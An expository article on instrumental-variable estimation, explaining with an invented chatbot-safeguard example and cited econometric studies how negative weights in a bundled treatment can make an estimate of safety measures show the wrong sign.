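# Can an instrumental-variable estimate of a bundle of AI safety measures have the wrong sign? Negative weights in composite treatments

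## Instruments, natural experiments and bundles of safety measures

Instrumental-variable estimation is a statistical method for measuring the effect of a treatment that was not assigned at random. The analyst finds an outside event, such as a lottery or a rule change, that pushed some people toward the treatment but not other, similar people, and compares the two groups. Economists use the method heavily, and medical researchers use it too. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) reports that roughly 30 percent of applied microeconomics working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research network, mention it.

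The method also suits people outside AI companies who want to evaluate the safety measures on those companies' chatbots. They usually cannot run experiments on the companies' users, so a natural experiment may be the best evidence they can get. But companies tend to introduce several measures together, and an analyst who records the package as one treatment gets a single estimate for it. That estimate can have the wrong sign, indicating harm even though every measure in the package helps, because some of the measures enter the calculation with a negative weight.

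### Confounding

Suppose a chatbot company offers an alert that lets users name a friend to be notified if their conversations show signs of self-harm. Users who enrol have 35 harmful conversations per 10,000, and users who do not enrol have 12.5. This difference is more likely to arise because people who already worry about themselves are the ones who enrol than because the alert causes harm. Their higher risk makes them more likely both to enrol and to have a harmful conversation. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, and the distortion it produces confounding.

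Real safeguards often have this problem by design. The feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) is an alert of this kind. It sends a notification only after automated monitoring and then human reviewers have found a serious concern. Comparing users whose cases triggered a notification with the rest therefore means comparing people in crisis with people who mostly are not.

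The same difficulty arises in hospitals, where there are real data. Baiocchi, Cheng and Small (2014), in *Instrumental variable methods for causal inference*, analyze records of 192,078 premature babies in Pennsylvania. Babies delivered at hospitals with high-level intensive care had 10.9 more deaths per 1,000 deliveries than babies delivered elsewhere, because doctors and mothers choose the best-equipped units for the babies at greatest risk. Adjusting for recorded factors such as birthweight and prematurity changes the difference to 4.2 fewer deaths per 1,000. But this adjustment can't account for important factors missing from the records, including fetal heart tracings and the severity of the mother's problems. The instrumental-variable estimate, which uses the family's travel time to the hospital to get around the missing records, is 5.9 fewer deaths per 1,000. Its confidence interval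 is wider (2.2 to 9.6 fewer), as is usual with this method.

### Natural experiments and instruments

In a natural experiment, something outside the analyst's control assigns a treatment in a way close to random. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2021) lists random variation in nature, institutional rules and policy changes among the usual sources. The instrument is the variable that records who was made more likely to get the treatment. In the Pennsylvania data, it is whether the nearest high-level hospital is at most ten minutes further away than the nearest ordinary one. An instrument must meet four conditions.

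Relevance means that the instrument shifts the treatment. Mothers who live near a high-level hospital deliver there more often, and an analyst can check this in the data.

Independence means that the instrument is unrelated to the confounders. Where a family lives should be unrelated to how sick the baby is. Baiocchi and colleagues note that independence would fail if cities were heavily polluted, because high-level hospitals tend to be urban. Data on related variables can make independence more or less believable but cannot prove it.

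The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment as measured. Plausible instruments often violate it. Researchers studying light therapy for newborns with jaundice considered using each hospital's usual practice as the instrument, since some hospitals use light therapy much more than others. The charts showed that the hospitals with more light therapy also gave more infant formula, which doctors think treats the same condition. Babies at those hospitals could therefore do better without receiving light therapy, because of a second treatment that the analyst had not measured.

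Monotonicity means that the instrument moves everyone's treatment in the same direction, if it moves it at all. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) gives an example where this probably fails. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. The official an applicant meets could serve as an instrument for admission, but monotonicity requires the lenient official to admit everyone the strict one would have admitted. If the officials weigh several criteria differently, some applicants will get in only with the strict one.

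### The ratio estimate

In the alert example, suppose the invented company shows an invitation to enrol to all users with even account numbers and to nobody else. Account numbers have nothing to do with risk, so the invitation can serve as the instrument. Suppose also that the population is made up of the groups below, which all use the chatbot equally often. The analyst can't see who belongs to which group, only the bottom row and how many users enrol.

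| Group | Share of users | Harmful conversations per 10,000, not invited | Harmful conversations per 10,000, invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol in any case | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Enrol only if invited | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| Never enrol | 70% | 10 | 10 |
| All users | 100% | 18 | 16 |

The effect of the instrument on the outcome is 16 − 18 = −2. This is the reduced form. The effect of the instrument on the treatment is the first stage: 30% of invited users enrol against 10% of the others, a difference of 0.20. The ratio estimate divides the one by the other:

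−2 / 0.20 = −10

The invitation changed what one user in five did. If it had no effect on anyone else, as the exclusion restriction requires, an average drop of 2 across all users means a drop of 10 within that fifth. This estimate matches the 30 − 20 in the second row, which the analyst never sees. The alarming raw comparison of 35 with 12.5 comes from the same population, and both figures follow from the table when half of all users are invited.

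Baiocchi and colleagues do this calculation on a trial of vitamin A for children. Mortality was 3.8 per 1,000 among children assigned to the vitamin and 6.4 per 1,000 among the others, so the reduced form is −2.6 per 1,000. Of the 12,094 children assigned to the vitamin, 9,675 took the pills, so the first stage is 0.80. The ratio is about 3.3 deaths averted per 1,000 children who took them.

### Whom the estimate describes

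The −10 is the average effect of the alert on users who enrol only if the company invites them. These users are called compliers, and the average effect on them is called the local average treatment effect. Always-takers enrol whether or not they are invited, and never-takers never enrol. The invitation doesn't change whether either group enrols, so comparing invited with uninvited users can't show what the alert does for them. In the example, the always-takers have the highest rate of harmful conversations, and a safety regulator would probably most like to know about them. The alert might help them far more than it helps the compliers, or it might do nothing for them.

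Data from Oregon show how wide that gap can be. In 2008 the state held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, estimate that coverage raised the share of compliers who saw a primary care doctor by 19 percentage points. For the whole population, the same data and assumptions are consistent with anything from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 42. Locher and colleagues also reviewed 309 applied studies from leading journals. Of those that estimated a local effect, 61% contained claims that wrongly suggested a different effect.

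Monotonicity matters because it rules out a fourth group, the defiers, whom the instrument moves in the opposite direction from the compliers. Imbens and Angrist show that if defiers exist, the reduced form can be zero or negative even when the treatment has a positive effect on everyone. Suppose an instrument moves twice as many people into a treatment as out of it, but those it moves out would have gained twice as much from the treatment as those it moves in. The losses then exactly cancel the gains, so the estimated effect is zero.

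### Two-stage least squares

Analysts usually obtain the estimate by two-stage least squares, which can also handle control variables and treatments that vary in amount. In the first stage, the analyst regresses the treatment on the instrument, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts the treatment from the instrument, and keeps the predicted values. In the alert example, the prediction is 0.30 for every invited user and 0.10 for every other user. In the second stage, the analyst regresses the outcome on those predictions. Harm falls from 18 to 16 as the prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so the slope is again −10. The procedure works because only the invitation makes the predictions differ between users, so the predictions don't reflect users' own worries, which strongly influenced actual enrolment.

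Write Z for the instrument, A for the treatment and Y for the outcome. With one instrument and no control variables, the quantity that the estimate approaches in a very large sample is

β_IV = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(A, Z)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities move together. This is the IV estimand. Divide top and bottom by the variance of Z and it becomes the reduced form over the first stage.

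When a treatment varies in amount, the instrumental-variable estimate is an effect per unit. A well-known example is schooling in the United States, where children born early in the year start school older and so can legally leave with fewer years of education. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, use the 1970 census to compare men born in the first quarter of the year with men born in the last. The first group had 0.1758 fewer years of education and weekly wages about 0.9% lower (0.00935 on a logarithmic scale). Dividing the wage difference by the schooling difference gives 0.053, or roughly 5.3% more pay for each year of school. They prove that such an estimate is a weighted average of the effects of each additional year, such as going from ten years of schooling to eleven, among the people whom the instrument moved across that step.

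### From one safeguard to a bundle

"A year of schooling" is less uniform than that calculation suggests. A year of kindergarten and a year of high school both count as one year, but few people would expect them to have the same effect on a man's wages. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lost in Aggregation* that many popular treatments in this literature have the same problem. National income and calorie intake, for example, are totals of parts that may have quite different effects. The standard theory excludes such treatments by assumption. Before introducing the instrument, Baiocchi and colleagues list the assumption that the treatment does not come in versions with different effects.

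Safety measures on chatbots are a clear example of a treatment with versions. The changes described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) were a retrained model, wider access to crisis hotlines, rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminders to take a break. A bundle, or composite treatment, is a set of distinct measures that an analyst records as one treatment, and each measure is a component.

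The example that runs through everything below is invented, numbers included. An imaginary provider has two measures. Component 1 is classifier strictness, the level at which an automatic filter blocks a message. Component 2 is crisis referral, the readiness with which the chatbot directs a user to a helpline. The provider sets each on a numbered scale for each account. An outside analyst sees only their sum, a safeguard score, so that

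A = A₁ + A₂

and an account with a score of 8 may have strict filtering and few referrals, or the reverse. The outcome Y is the number of harmful conversations per 10,000, which makes a negative effect good news. One more step of strictness, with referral held fixed, changes the outcome by β₁ = −1. One more step of referral, with strictness held fixed, changes it by β₂ = −3. These are the component effects, and the analyst knows neither. Both measures help.

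Suppose the instrument is a software release that the provider sends to even-numbered accounts some weeks before the rest. The release changes only the two settings. The component responses, δ₁ for strictness and δ₂ for referral, are the amounts by which it changes each setting. The analyst cannot observe these either, only the change in the total.

If the release raises both settings by one step, harm falls by 1 + 3 = 4, the score rises by 2, and the ratio estimate is −2 per point. If it instead raises strictness by three steps and referral by one, harm falls by 3 + 3 = 6, the score rises by 4, and the estimate is −1.5. The measures and their effects are the same in both cases, but the estimate differs because the release changes the settings in different proportions. Neither −2 nor −1.5 is the effect of anything the provider could switch on by itself. A release might also raise one setting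 while lowering the other.

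## How the weights arise and when the sign flips

A release that raises one setting and lowers the other can make two helpful measures look harmful. The cause is arithmetic, so the problem remains even with a huge sample and an instrument that is as good as randomly assigned. It appears even in the simplest linear model of a bundle, which Tsao and colleagues set out.

### The estimate in a linear model

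Let U be an unobserved confounder (such as how distressed a user is) and A₁ to A_k the components of the bundle A. Three equations connect them to the instrument Z and the outcome Y:

A_j = δ_j Z + γ_j U + noise

A = α₁A₁ + … + α_kA_k

Y = β₁A₁ + … + β_kA_k + γ_Y U + noise

In the first equation, each component responds to the instrument by its own amount, δ_j, and also depends on the confounder. The second equation is a non-causal scoring rule in which each unit of component j adds α_j points to the score. In the running example, every step of either setting counts as one point, so both α's are 1. In the third equation, each component has its own effect on harm. The score A does not appear there because blocked messages and helpline numbers affect users, while the analyst's total does not.

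The IV estimand is Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(A, Z). Since Z is unrelated to U and to the noise, those terms drop out of both covariances, and the covariance of component j with Z is simply δ_j Var(Z). Adding up the components according to the scoring rule gives

Cov(A, Z) = (α₁δ₁ + … + α_kδ_k) Var(Z)

and adding them up according to their effects gives

Cov(Y, Z) = (β₁δ₁ + … + β_kδ_k) Var(Z).

Var(Z) cancels in the ratio, which leaves

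β_IV = Σ β_j δ_j / Σ α_j δ_j.

The γ's no longer appear, so the instrument has removed the confounding, as it should. But the δ's remain, so the estimate depends on how this particular release changed each setting as well as on how well the settings work.

### The ratio as a weighted average

Multiplying and dividing each term in the numerator by its α_j gives the same quantity in a more revealing form:

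β_IV = Σ (α_j δ_j / Σ α_l δ_l) × (β_j / α_j)

The factor on the right, β_j / α_j, is the component's effect per point of the score. The factor in front of it is the weight, which is the share of the total change in the score that came from component j. The weights add up to one, so the estimate is a weighted average of the effects per point. In the earlier release that raised strictness by three steps and referral by one, the weights were 3/4 and 1/4, so the average is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−3) = −1.5, as before.

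A component gets a negative weight exactly when its contribution to the score moves in the opposite direction from the total. For example, if the total rises by 2 because one component rises by 3 and another falls by 1, their weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Calling these weights "shares" of the change is therefore natural only when all components move in the same direction.

The weights contain no β, so they don't depend on how well the measures work. An analyst who studied the same release's effect on user complaints would get the same weights. *Interpreting Instrumental Variable Estimands with Unobserved Treatment Heterogeneity* (Harris, 2022) builds an estimation method on this fact. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that negative weights can also arise without an instrument, in a plain comparison of totals under random assignment.

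### A release that lowers one safeguard

Suppose the provider decides its filter blocks too many innocent messages. The next release lowers strictness by one step and raises referral by three, so δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = +3. The score rises by 2, and the weights are −0.5 on strictness and 1.5 on referral.

With the component effects used so far, −1 for strictness and −3 for referral, the estimate is

(−0.5) × (−1) + 1.5 × (−3) = 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.

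The estimate of −4 has the right sign but overstates the size of the effect, because neither measure has that large an effect per point. An average with no negative weights always lies between the smallest and largest numbers being averaged.

Now change the effects and keep the release. Suppose the provider had a much better filter, and that users had seen the helpline message so often that many ignored it. One more step of strictness then changes harm by β₁ = −4, and one more step of referral by β₂ = −1. The example keeps these two values from here on, unless the text gives others. The weights are the same as before, and the estimate is

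(−0.5) × (−4) + 1.5 × (−1) = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5.

Each extra point of safeguards now appears to add half a harmful conversation per 10,000, although both measures reduce harm. More data would narrow the confidence interval around +0.5 without correcting the sign reversal.

| | Strictness | Referral | Whole bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more step on harm | −4 | −1 | |
| Change in the setting caused by the release | −1 | +3 | +2 |
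| Resulting change in harm | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Weight in the estimate | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Contribution to the estimate | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The release can be split into two moves. First, the provider swaps one step of strictness for one step of referral, which leaves the score unchanged and raises harm by 3. Then it adds two more steps of referral, which raises the score by 2 and lowers harm by 2. The ratio divides the net change in harm from both moves by the points from the added referral alone, so the harm caused by the swap is attributed to the extra points. Harris describes the same problem for treatments that people either get or don't get. If an instrument moves enough people between versions of a treatment, the estimate reflects the difference between the versions and not their average effect.

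The sign can also flip in the other direction. Under this release, two harmful measures with effects of +4 and +1 would have given an estimate of −0.5, so the bundle would have looked beneficial.

### What the release really did

The reduced form of +1 in this example is correct, because the release caused one more harmful conversation per 10,000 in the accounts that received it. This is the causal effect of the instrument. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) treats it as a quantity in its own right, though usually as a step toward the effect of the treatment. Harris shows that a valid instrument still identifies this effect when the treatment has hidden versions, provided the instrument affects the outcome only through those versions.

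The first stage is also correct, because the score did rise by 2. Even the ratio is correct if the analyst reads it literally. *Full Matching Approach to Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2014), a study of malaria and stunted growth in children, defines an "effect ratio" as the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the exposure. This interpretation requires neither the exclusion restriction nor monotonicity. In the example, the ratio correctly describes the release as adding half a harmful conversation for each point by which it raised the score.

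The error comes with the next step, when someone reads +0.5 as what another point of safeguards would do. That reading needs the exclusion restriction to hold for the score, and it doesn't. The release works through two settings, and their sum does not capture what it did to them. Suppose a regulator takes the estimate at face value and tells the provider to lower both settings by one step. The estimate predicts that harm will fall by 1. In fact it will rise by 5. Reversing the release, on the other hand, would lower harm by 1, just as the reduced form implies. So the natural experiment contains good evidence against this release and no evidence against safeguards. (What "one more point of safeguards" would even mean, when a provider can add it in many ways, is a separate difficulty.)

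### How unequal the effects must be

With two components, a negative weight of −w on one means a weight of 1 + w on the other. Suppose both measures reduce harm. Write b₁ for the size of the effect per point of the negatively weighted measure, and b₂ for the size of the other's. Then

β_IV = w b₁ − (1 + w) b₂

and this is above zero, the wrong sign, only if

b₁ / b₂ > (1 + w) / w.

In the example, w = 0.5, so the threshold is 3. Strictness is four times as effective as referral, so the sign flips. At exactly three times, the estimate would be zero, and below that the sign would be correct. With the original effects of −1 and −3, strictness was only a third as effective as referral, so the same weights gave the correct sign.

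The threshold also equals the number of points the release added through one measure divided by the number it removed through the other, here 3 to 1. A reversal therefore happens when the release removes fewer points than it adds, but the removed points were worth more in total. The smaller the negative weight, the larger the difference in effectiveness a reversal requires. At w = 0.1, the negatively weighted measure must be more than 11 times as effective as the other. At w = 1 it must be more than twice as effective, and at w = 4 more than 1.25 times as effective.

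The threshold is always above 1, so negative weights are necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. If the measures have equal effects per point, a reversal is impossible however large w is. Tsao and colleagues call this condition proportional aggregation, meaning that β_j = τα_j for every component, with the same τ. The estimate then equals τ however the release changed the individual settings, as long as the total changed.

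The estimate also depends on how the analyst scores the measures, because effects are measured per point. Suppose the users and the release stay the same, but the analyst counts each step of strictness as four points instead of one. The release then changes the score by −4 + 3 = −1 and still raises harm by 1, so the estimate is −1 per point, which is correct for both measures. If a step of strictness counts as two points, the score rises by 1 and the estimate is +1, which again has the wrong sign. To choose four points, the analyst would already have to know that strictness works four times as well as the other measure.

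An example from Harris falls exactly at the threshold where the sign flips. College comes in a low-return and a high-return version, and the high-return version raises wages twice as much. A randomly assigned scholarship pays only for low-return subjects. For every student it draws into college, it moves another from the high-return to the low-return version. Low-return attendance therefore rises by two and high-return attendance falls by one, so the weights are 2 and −1. If the low-return version has an effect of 1, the estimate is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, even though college raises everyone's wages.

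The same formula covers people who respond in opposite directions to a single treatment. *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024) explains a 1996 result by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin for the case where monotonicity fails. The weights are 1 + λ on the compliers and −λ on the defiers, where λ is the share of defiers divided by the amount by which the share of compliers exceeds it. If both groups have the same average effect, the bias disappears. With a bundle, the sign can reverse even when every user responds identically, so an analyst can't rule out a reversal by arguing that there are no defiers.

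With more than two components, let w be the absolute value of the sum of the negative weights. The same threshold then applies to the ratio of the weighted average effect of the negatively weighted measures to that of the rest. If no measure is more than R times as effective per point as any other, the sign cannot reverse as long as w is at most 1/(R − 1). For R = 3, the negative weights can add up to −0.5, and for R = 5, only −0.25. Justifying a value of R requires knowledge of the measures, and calculating w requires data on the component responses.

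Macroeconomists face a version of this problem when they average the effects of shocks of different sizes. *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects* (2025) proves that credible restrictions on those effects can keep negative weights from reversing the sign, because the analyst can then rewrite the average with weights that are all zero or positive. For a single measure introduced at different dates, *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (2026) finds that sign reversals are fairly uncommon in practice. That is mildly reassuring, but those weights come from timing, so the finding is little evidence of how often companies cut back one safeguard when they add another.

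Bundles also seem more likely than most treatments to have components with very unequal effects, because some safeguards do almost nothing. Suppose a provider removes three steps of a boilerplate warning, each of which lowers harm by only 0.1, and adds one step of strictness, which lowers harm by 4. Harm falls by 3.7 and the score falls by 2, so the ratio is −3.7 / −2 = +1.85, which makes safeguards as a whole look harmful. The sign flips because the ratio of effects is 40, well above the threshold of 3.

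### When the total barely moves

Opposite movements also shrink the denominator, which can be worse than a modest wrong sign. In the table, the release always lowers strictness by one step, with an effect of −4 per step, and only the average number of steps by which it raises referral varies.

| Rise in referral | Change in score | Change in harm | Weight on strictness | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
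| 5 | +4 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | +2.9 | −10 | +29 |
| 1 | 0 | +3 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +3.1 | +10 | −31 |

Between the rows for 1.1 and 0.9, the release and the harm it causes hardly change, but the estimate jumps from +29 to −31. The sign is right again because the score now falls along with the safeguard that matters most, but −31 per point is far too large, since no step of any measure is worth more than 4.

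Econometricians already worry about instruments with a small first stage, which they call weak instruments. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, argue that this worry is mostly overdone when there is a single instrument. The estimate becomes less precise as the first stage shrinks, but its standard error grows accordingly, so the confidence interval still covers the true value about as often as it should. This holds as long as what they call endogeneity stays below about 0.76 in absolute value. Endogeneity is the correlation between the sampling error in the first stage and the error left in the reduced form after subtracting the part the treatment explains. In the three well-known studies they examine, it never exceeds 0.47.

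With an ordinary weak instrument, the reduced form shrinks along with the first stage, because an instrument that barely changes the treatment can barely change the outcome. This need not hold for a bundle whose components respond to the instrument in opposite directions. In the table, the reduced form stays near 3 as the first stage approaches zero, so the true ratio of the two grows without limit. In Angrist and Kolesár's formula, this pushes endogeneity toward 1 in absolute value, where their reassurance no longer applies.

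Angrist and Kolesár also find that discarding estimates whose first stage has the unexpected sign roughly halves the median bias, with almost no downside. *Unbiased Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Known First-Stage Sign* (2015) uses the known sign to construct an unbiased estimator, whereas the conventional estimator with one instrument has no mean. Both methods require the analyst to know which way the instrument moves the treatment. That is usually obvious for a scholarship and college attendance, but for a release that lowers one safeguard and raises another, it depends on which change was bigger and how the analyst scored them. If the true first stage is 0.1 and its standard error is also 0.1, about 16% of samples will show the score falling, and the estimate will change sign in those samples.

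A strong first stage does not rule out the problem either. The release that produced +0.5 raised the score by two points, and in a large sample it would pass any test of instrument strength. Those tests measure the net change in the total score, so they can't detect that one component moved in the opposite direction.

### Three ways an estimate can mislead

People who say that an estimate has "the wrong sign" may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ.

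In a **reversal against every part**, the estimate indicates harm when all the measures help, or help when all of them do harm. This requires negative weights and effects unequal enough to pass the threshold. The estimate of +0.5 is an example.

A single estimate can hide a harmful measure in the bundle. Suppose the referral message annoys people, so that each step raises harm by 1, while each step of strictness still lowers it by 4. A release that raises both by one step gives (−4 + 1) / 2 = −1.5. Both weights are positive and the bundle did reduce harm, but the provider would do better without the referrals. If the release instead raises strictness by one step and referral by five, the estimate is (−4 + 5) / 6, or about +0.17, which makes a useful filter look harmful. *Logit-based alternatives to two-stage least squares* (2023) warns of the same problem with groups of people, where effects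 that differ in sign can make even an average with only positive weights positive or negative, depending on who gets the most weight. Better weights can't solve this, because no single number can have the right sign for two measures that work in opposite directions, so the analyst has to estimate their effects separately.

**An estimate with the right sign but the wrong size** is probably the easiest case to overlook. In the first row of the table above, where referral rises by five steps, the estimate is −0.25 per point, a quarter of the weaker measure's effect and a sixteenth of the stronger one's. In a study with an ordinary amount of noise, it would probably come out as "no detectable effect", and a reader could conclude that two working safeguards are useless. An estimate can also overstate the effect, as with the −4 from measures worth 1 and 3.

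Even when all the weights are positive, the estimate can be the wrong size. A component that has no effect still adds points to the score, which pulls the estimate toward zero. If strictness rises by one step and an inert measure by three, the total effect of −4 is spread over four points, so the estimate is −4 / 4 = −1 per point. In *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, Poirier and Słoczyński (2024) study the corresponding problem for groups of people. They show that if the weights are positive but very uneven, the estimate may equal the average effect for only a small part of the population the analyst wanted to describe.

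### Measures that go up together

If an instrument raises every measure at once, the estimate cannot have the opposite sign to every measure's effect. Each term α_j δ_j is positive (assuming the score counts every safeguard in its favour), so each weight lies between zero and one and the estimate lies between the smallest and largest effects per point. In the example, a release that raises both settings by one step gives an estimate of −2.5. Raising strictness by three steps and referral by one gives −3.25, while raising strictness by one and referral by three gives −1.75. Any combination of increases gives an estimate between −4 and −1.

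The argument also works without weights. If every measure helps and the release raises every setting, harm must fall and the score must rise, so their ratio is negative. A release that lowers every setting also gives a negative estimate, because both changes reverse sign. If the release changes only one setting, that setting gets a weight of one and the estimate is exactly its effect per point, although the analyst will attribute it to the bundle.

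Harris proves the equivalent result for binary treatments. If an instrument moves people into versions of a treatment, but never out of them or between them, it gives an average with no negative weights. Poirier and Słoczyński call an estimand "weakly causal" if it is sure to have the right sign whenever all the effects have the same sign. A negative weight removes that guarantee, even when the estimand happens to have the right sign.

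The measures must go up together as the analyst scores them, relative to the accounts that did not get the release. A company's announcement may list five new safeguards but omit an older one that they replace. If the score also includes the old safeguard, its weight is negative. Measures can also interfere with each other. In the running example, referral is a setting. If an analyst instead counts the referrals that users receive, a stricter filter may lower the count by blocking messages that would otherwise have led to a referral. One recorded component then falls even though the provider raised every setting.

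Only data on the separate components can reveal this. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (2026) derives conditions that an estimate must meet to have a causal interpretation when it groups several distinct treatments together. An analyst can test these conditions, but only with data on the ungrouped treatments.

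## What the true effect of a bundle is

The estimate of +0.5 has the wrong sign for both measures in the bundle. A regulator may instead want to know what one more point of safeguards would do, which depends on how the provider adds the point. The provider could raise strictness by one step, which lowers harm by 4, or raise referral by one step, which lowers harm by 1. It could also add the point by raising strictness two steps and lowering referral one, which lowers harm by 7, or by raising referral two steps and lowering strictness one, which raises harm by 2.

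### Ambiguous interventions

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the problem with an invented example about cholesterol. Researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that the total has two parts, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the example, about 48% of the population has heart disease. Among people with a "medium" total, the risk is 80% if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 10% if HDL is high and LDL is low. Setting someone's cholesterol to medium may therefore raise or lower their risk, so Spirtes and Scheines call the intervention ambiguous.

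An analyst who knows about the ambiguity can report the whole range, weigh the possibilities by how likely they seem, or answer "can't tell". Reporting one figure as if it were the only one is misleading. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomized trial would produce this misleading answer. A trial of one diet measures that diet's effect correctly, but its data would not show that a different diet that changes the total by the same amount could have the opposite effect.

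Something like this seems to have happened in diet experiments on heart disease. Some found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) attributes the conflict to the diets changing LDL and HDL differently. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues about the same example that perhaps no causal diagram containing only total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate.

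Medical researchers call this problem multiple versions of treatment. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. "The patient's outcome after surgery" is a single quantity only if it would be the same whoever operated. VanderWeele named this condition treatment variation irrelevance in 2009. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another, since two surgeons might have equal survival rates but leave different scars.

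VanderWeele and Hernan show that even when a treatment has several versions, the ordinary comparison in a randomized trial measures a real effect. For surgery, this is the average effect under the current allocation of patients to surgeons, which may be what patients who can't choose their surgeon want to know. But a finding that surgery is better might not hold under a different allocation.

To predict the effect of a different allocation, the analyst has to specify it. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss an earlier study of what would happen to heart disease if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. In one version of the policy, people who now exercise less than that would exercise for exactly 30 minutes. In the other, each of them would exercise for a time drawn at random from the times of similar people who already meet the target. Everyone meets the target under both versions,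 but the second involves more exercise.

Some epidemiologists think this demand for precision goes too far. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop researchers from treating states such as obesity as causes, because people can lose weight in several ways with different effects on mortality. That objection is reasonable when the goal is to explain why a disease is common. It matters less to a provider about to change its settings, because the provider has to choose some combination of them anyway. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues, on more technical grounds, that the rule linking observed to hypothetical outcomes is a theorem and needs no amendment when versions of a treatment have side effects. Even if that is right, an analyst can't predict what an extra point will do without knowing which settings will change.

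### Writing the plan into the target

Tsao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by including the plan in the definition of the effect. For each value a that someone might set the bundle to, they specify a probability distribution over the combinations of components that would produce it. They call this the aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution, shortened here to the intervention distribution. They argue that every causal claim about a bundle depends on such a distribution, which usually goes unstated.

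The distribution must meet three conditions if the resulting effect is to have the usual meaning of a coefficient in a linear model.

To be surgical, an intervention must cut each component off from its usual causes. Suppose the provider's software automatically tightens the filter for users who seem distressed. Accounts that reached a score of 8 this way would belong to more distressed users, so comparing them with the rest would not measure the effect of setting the score to 8. The comparison could show a difference in outcomes even if neither measure did anything.

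After the intervention, the components must also add up to the stated score under the original aggregation rule. A provider can't raise the score by counting each step of strictness double.

Value independence means that one more point has the same effect wherever the score starts. A provider that raised referral to its maximum before changing the filter would break this condition. The first few points would each lower harm by 1 and later points by 4, so no single number could describe the effect of a point.

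A simple kind of plan meets all three conditions. When the provider sets the score to a, let component j have the average value c_j + d_j a. The slope d_j is the number of steps by which component j changes for each extra point of the score. It can be negative. Since the components have to account for exactly one point,

Σ α_j d_j = 1

and because each step of component j changes the outcome by β_j, the effect of one more point is

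Σ β_j d_j.

Tsao and colleagues call this the aggregate causal effect and judge the IV estimand against it. Random variation around the average values doesn't change the aggregate effect, as long as the total stays correct. In the running example, both α's are 1, so d₁ and d₂ must add up to 1.

| How the provider adds one point | d₁ (strictness) | d₂ (referral) | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
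| Strictness only | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Half a step of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Referral only | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Two steps of strictness, one fewer of referral | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| Two steps of referral, one fewer of strictness | −1 | 2 | +2 |
| Half a step less strictness, one and a half more of referral | −0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

An extra point could also follow the pattern the accounts already show. Tsao and colleagues find that d_j is then Cov(A_j, A) / Var(A). For example, if the two settings vary independently across accounts and referral has three times the variance of strictness, the slopes are 0.25 for strictness and 0.75 for referral, and a point is worth −1.75. This is one of many possible plans, and the IV estimand does not generally equal its effect either.

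### When the estimate equals the target

If every component has the same effect τ per point of the bundle, a condition called proportional aggregation, the choice of plan doesn't matter. The target is then Σ τα_j d_j = τ Σ α_j d_j = τ, and the IV estimand is also τ.

This might hold because the components happen to be equally effective, or because only their total matters to the outcome. For example, two safeguards might each make a user wait some number of seconds before sending a message. If how much users calm down depends only on the total wait, it doesn't matter which safeguard adds an extra second. Spirtes and Scheines describe a similar case, in which a medium cholesterol level gives a 30% risk of heart disease however it comes about. They call such an effect determinate, and note that it requires two probabilities to be exactly equal, which the causal structure alone gives no reason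 to expect. Strictness and referral do not meet this condition because their effects, −4 and −1, are not equal.

The estimate also equals the target when the planned change moves the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. Write

s_j = δ_j / Σ α_l δ_l

for the number of steps by which the instrument changed component j for each point it added to the score. If d_j = s_j for every component, the target and the estimand are the same sum. Tsao and colleagues call this an instrument-tuned intervention. In the running example every step counts as one point, so s₁ and s₂ are simply the weights, −0.5 and 1.5. Those are the slopes in the last row of the table. For a provider that plans to add points in that way, +0.5 is the right answer, even though both measures reduce harm. No other plan in this example has that effect.

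Proposition 1 in Tsao and colleagues covers both cases and everything between them. Choose any number τ and write r_j = β_j − τα_j, which measures how far component j departs from having an effect of τ per point. Then

target − estimand = Σ r_j (d_j − s_j).

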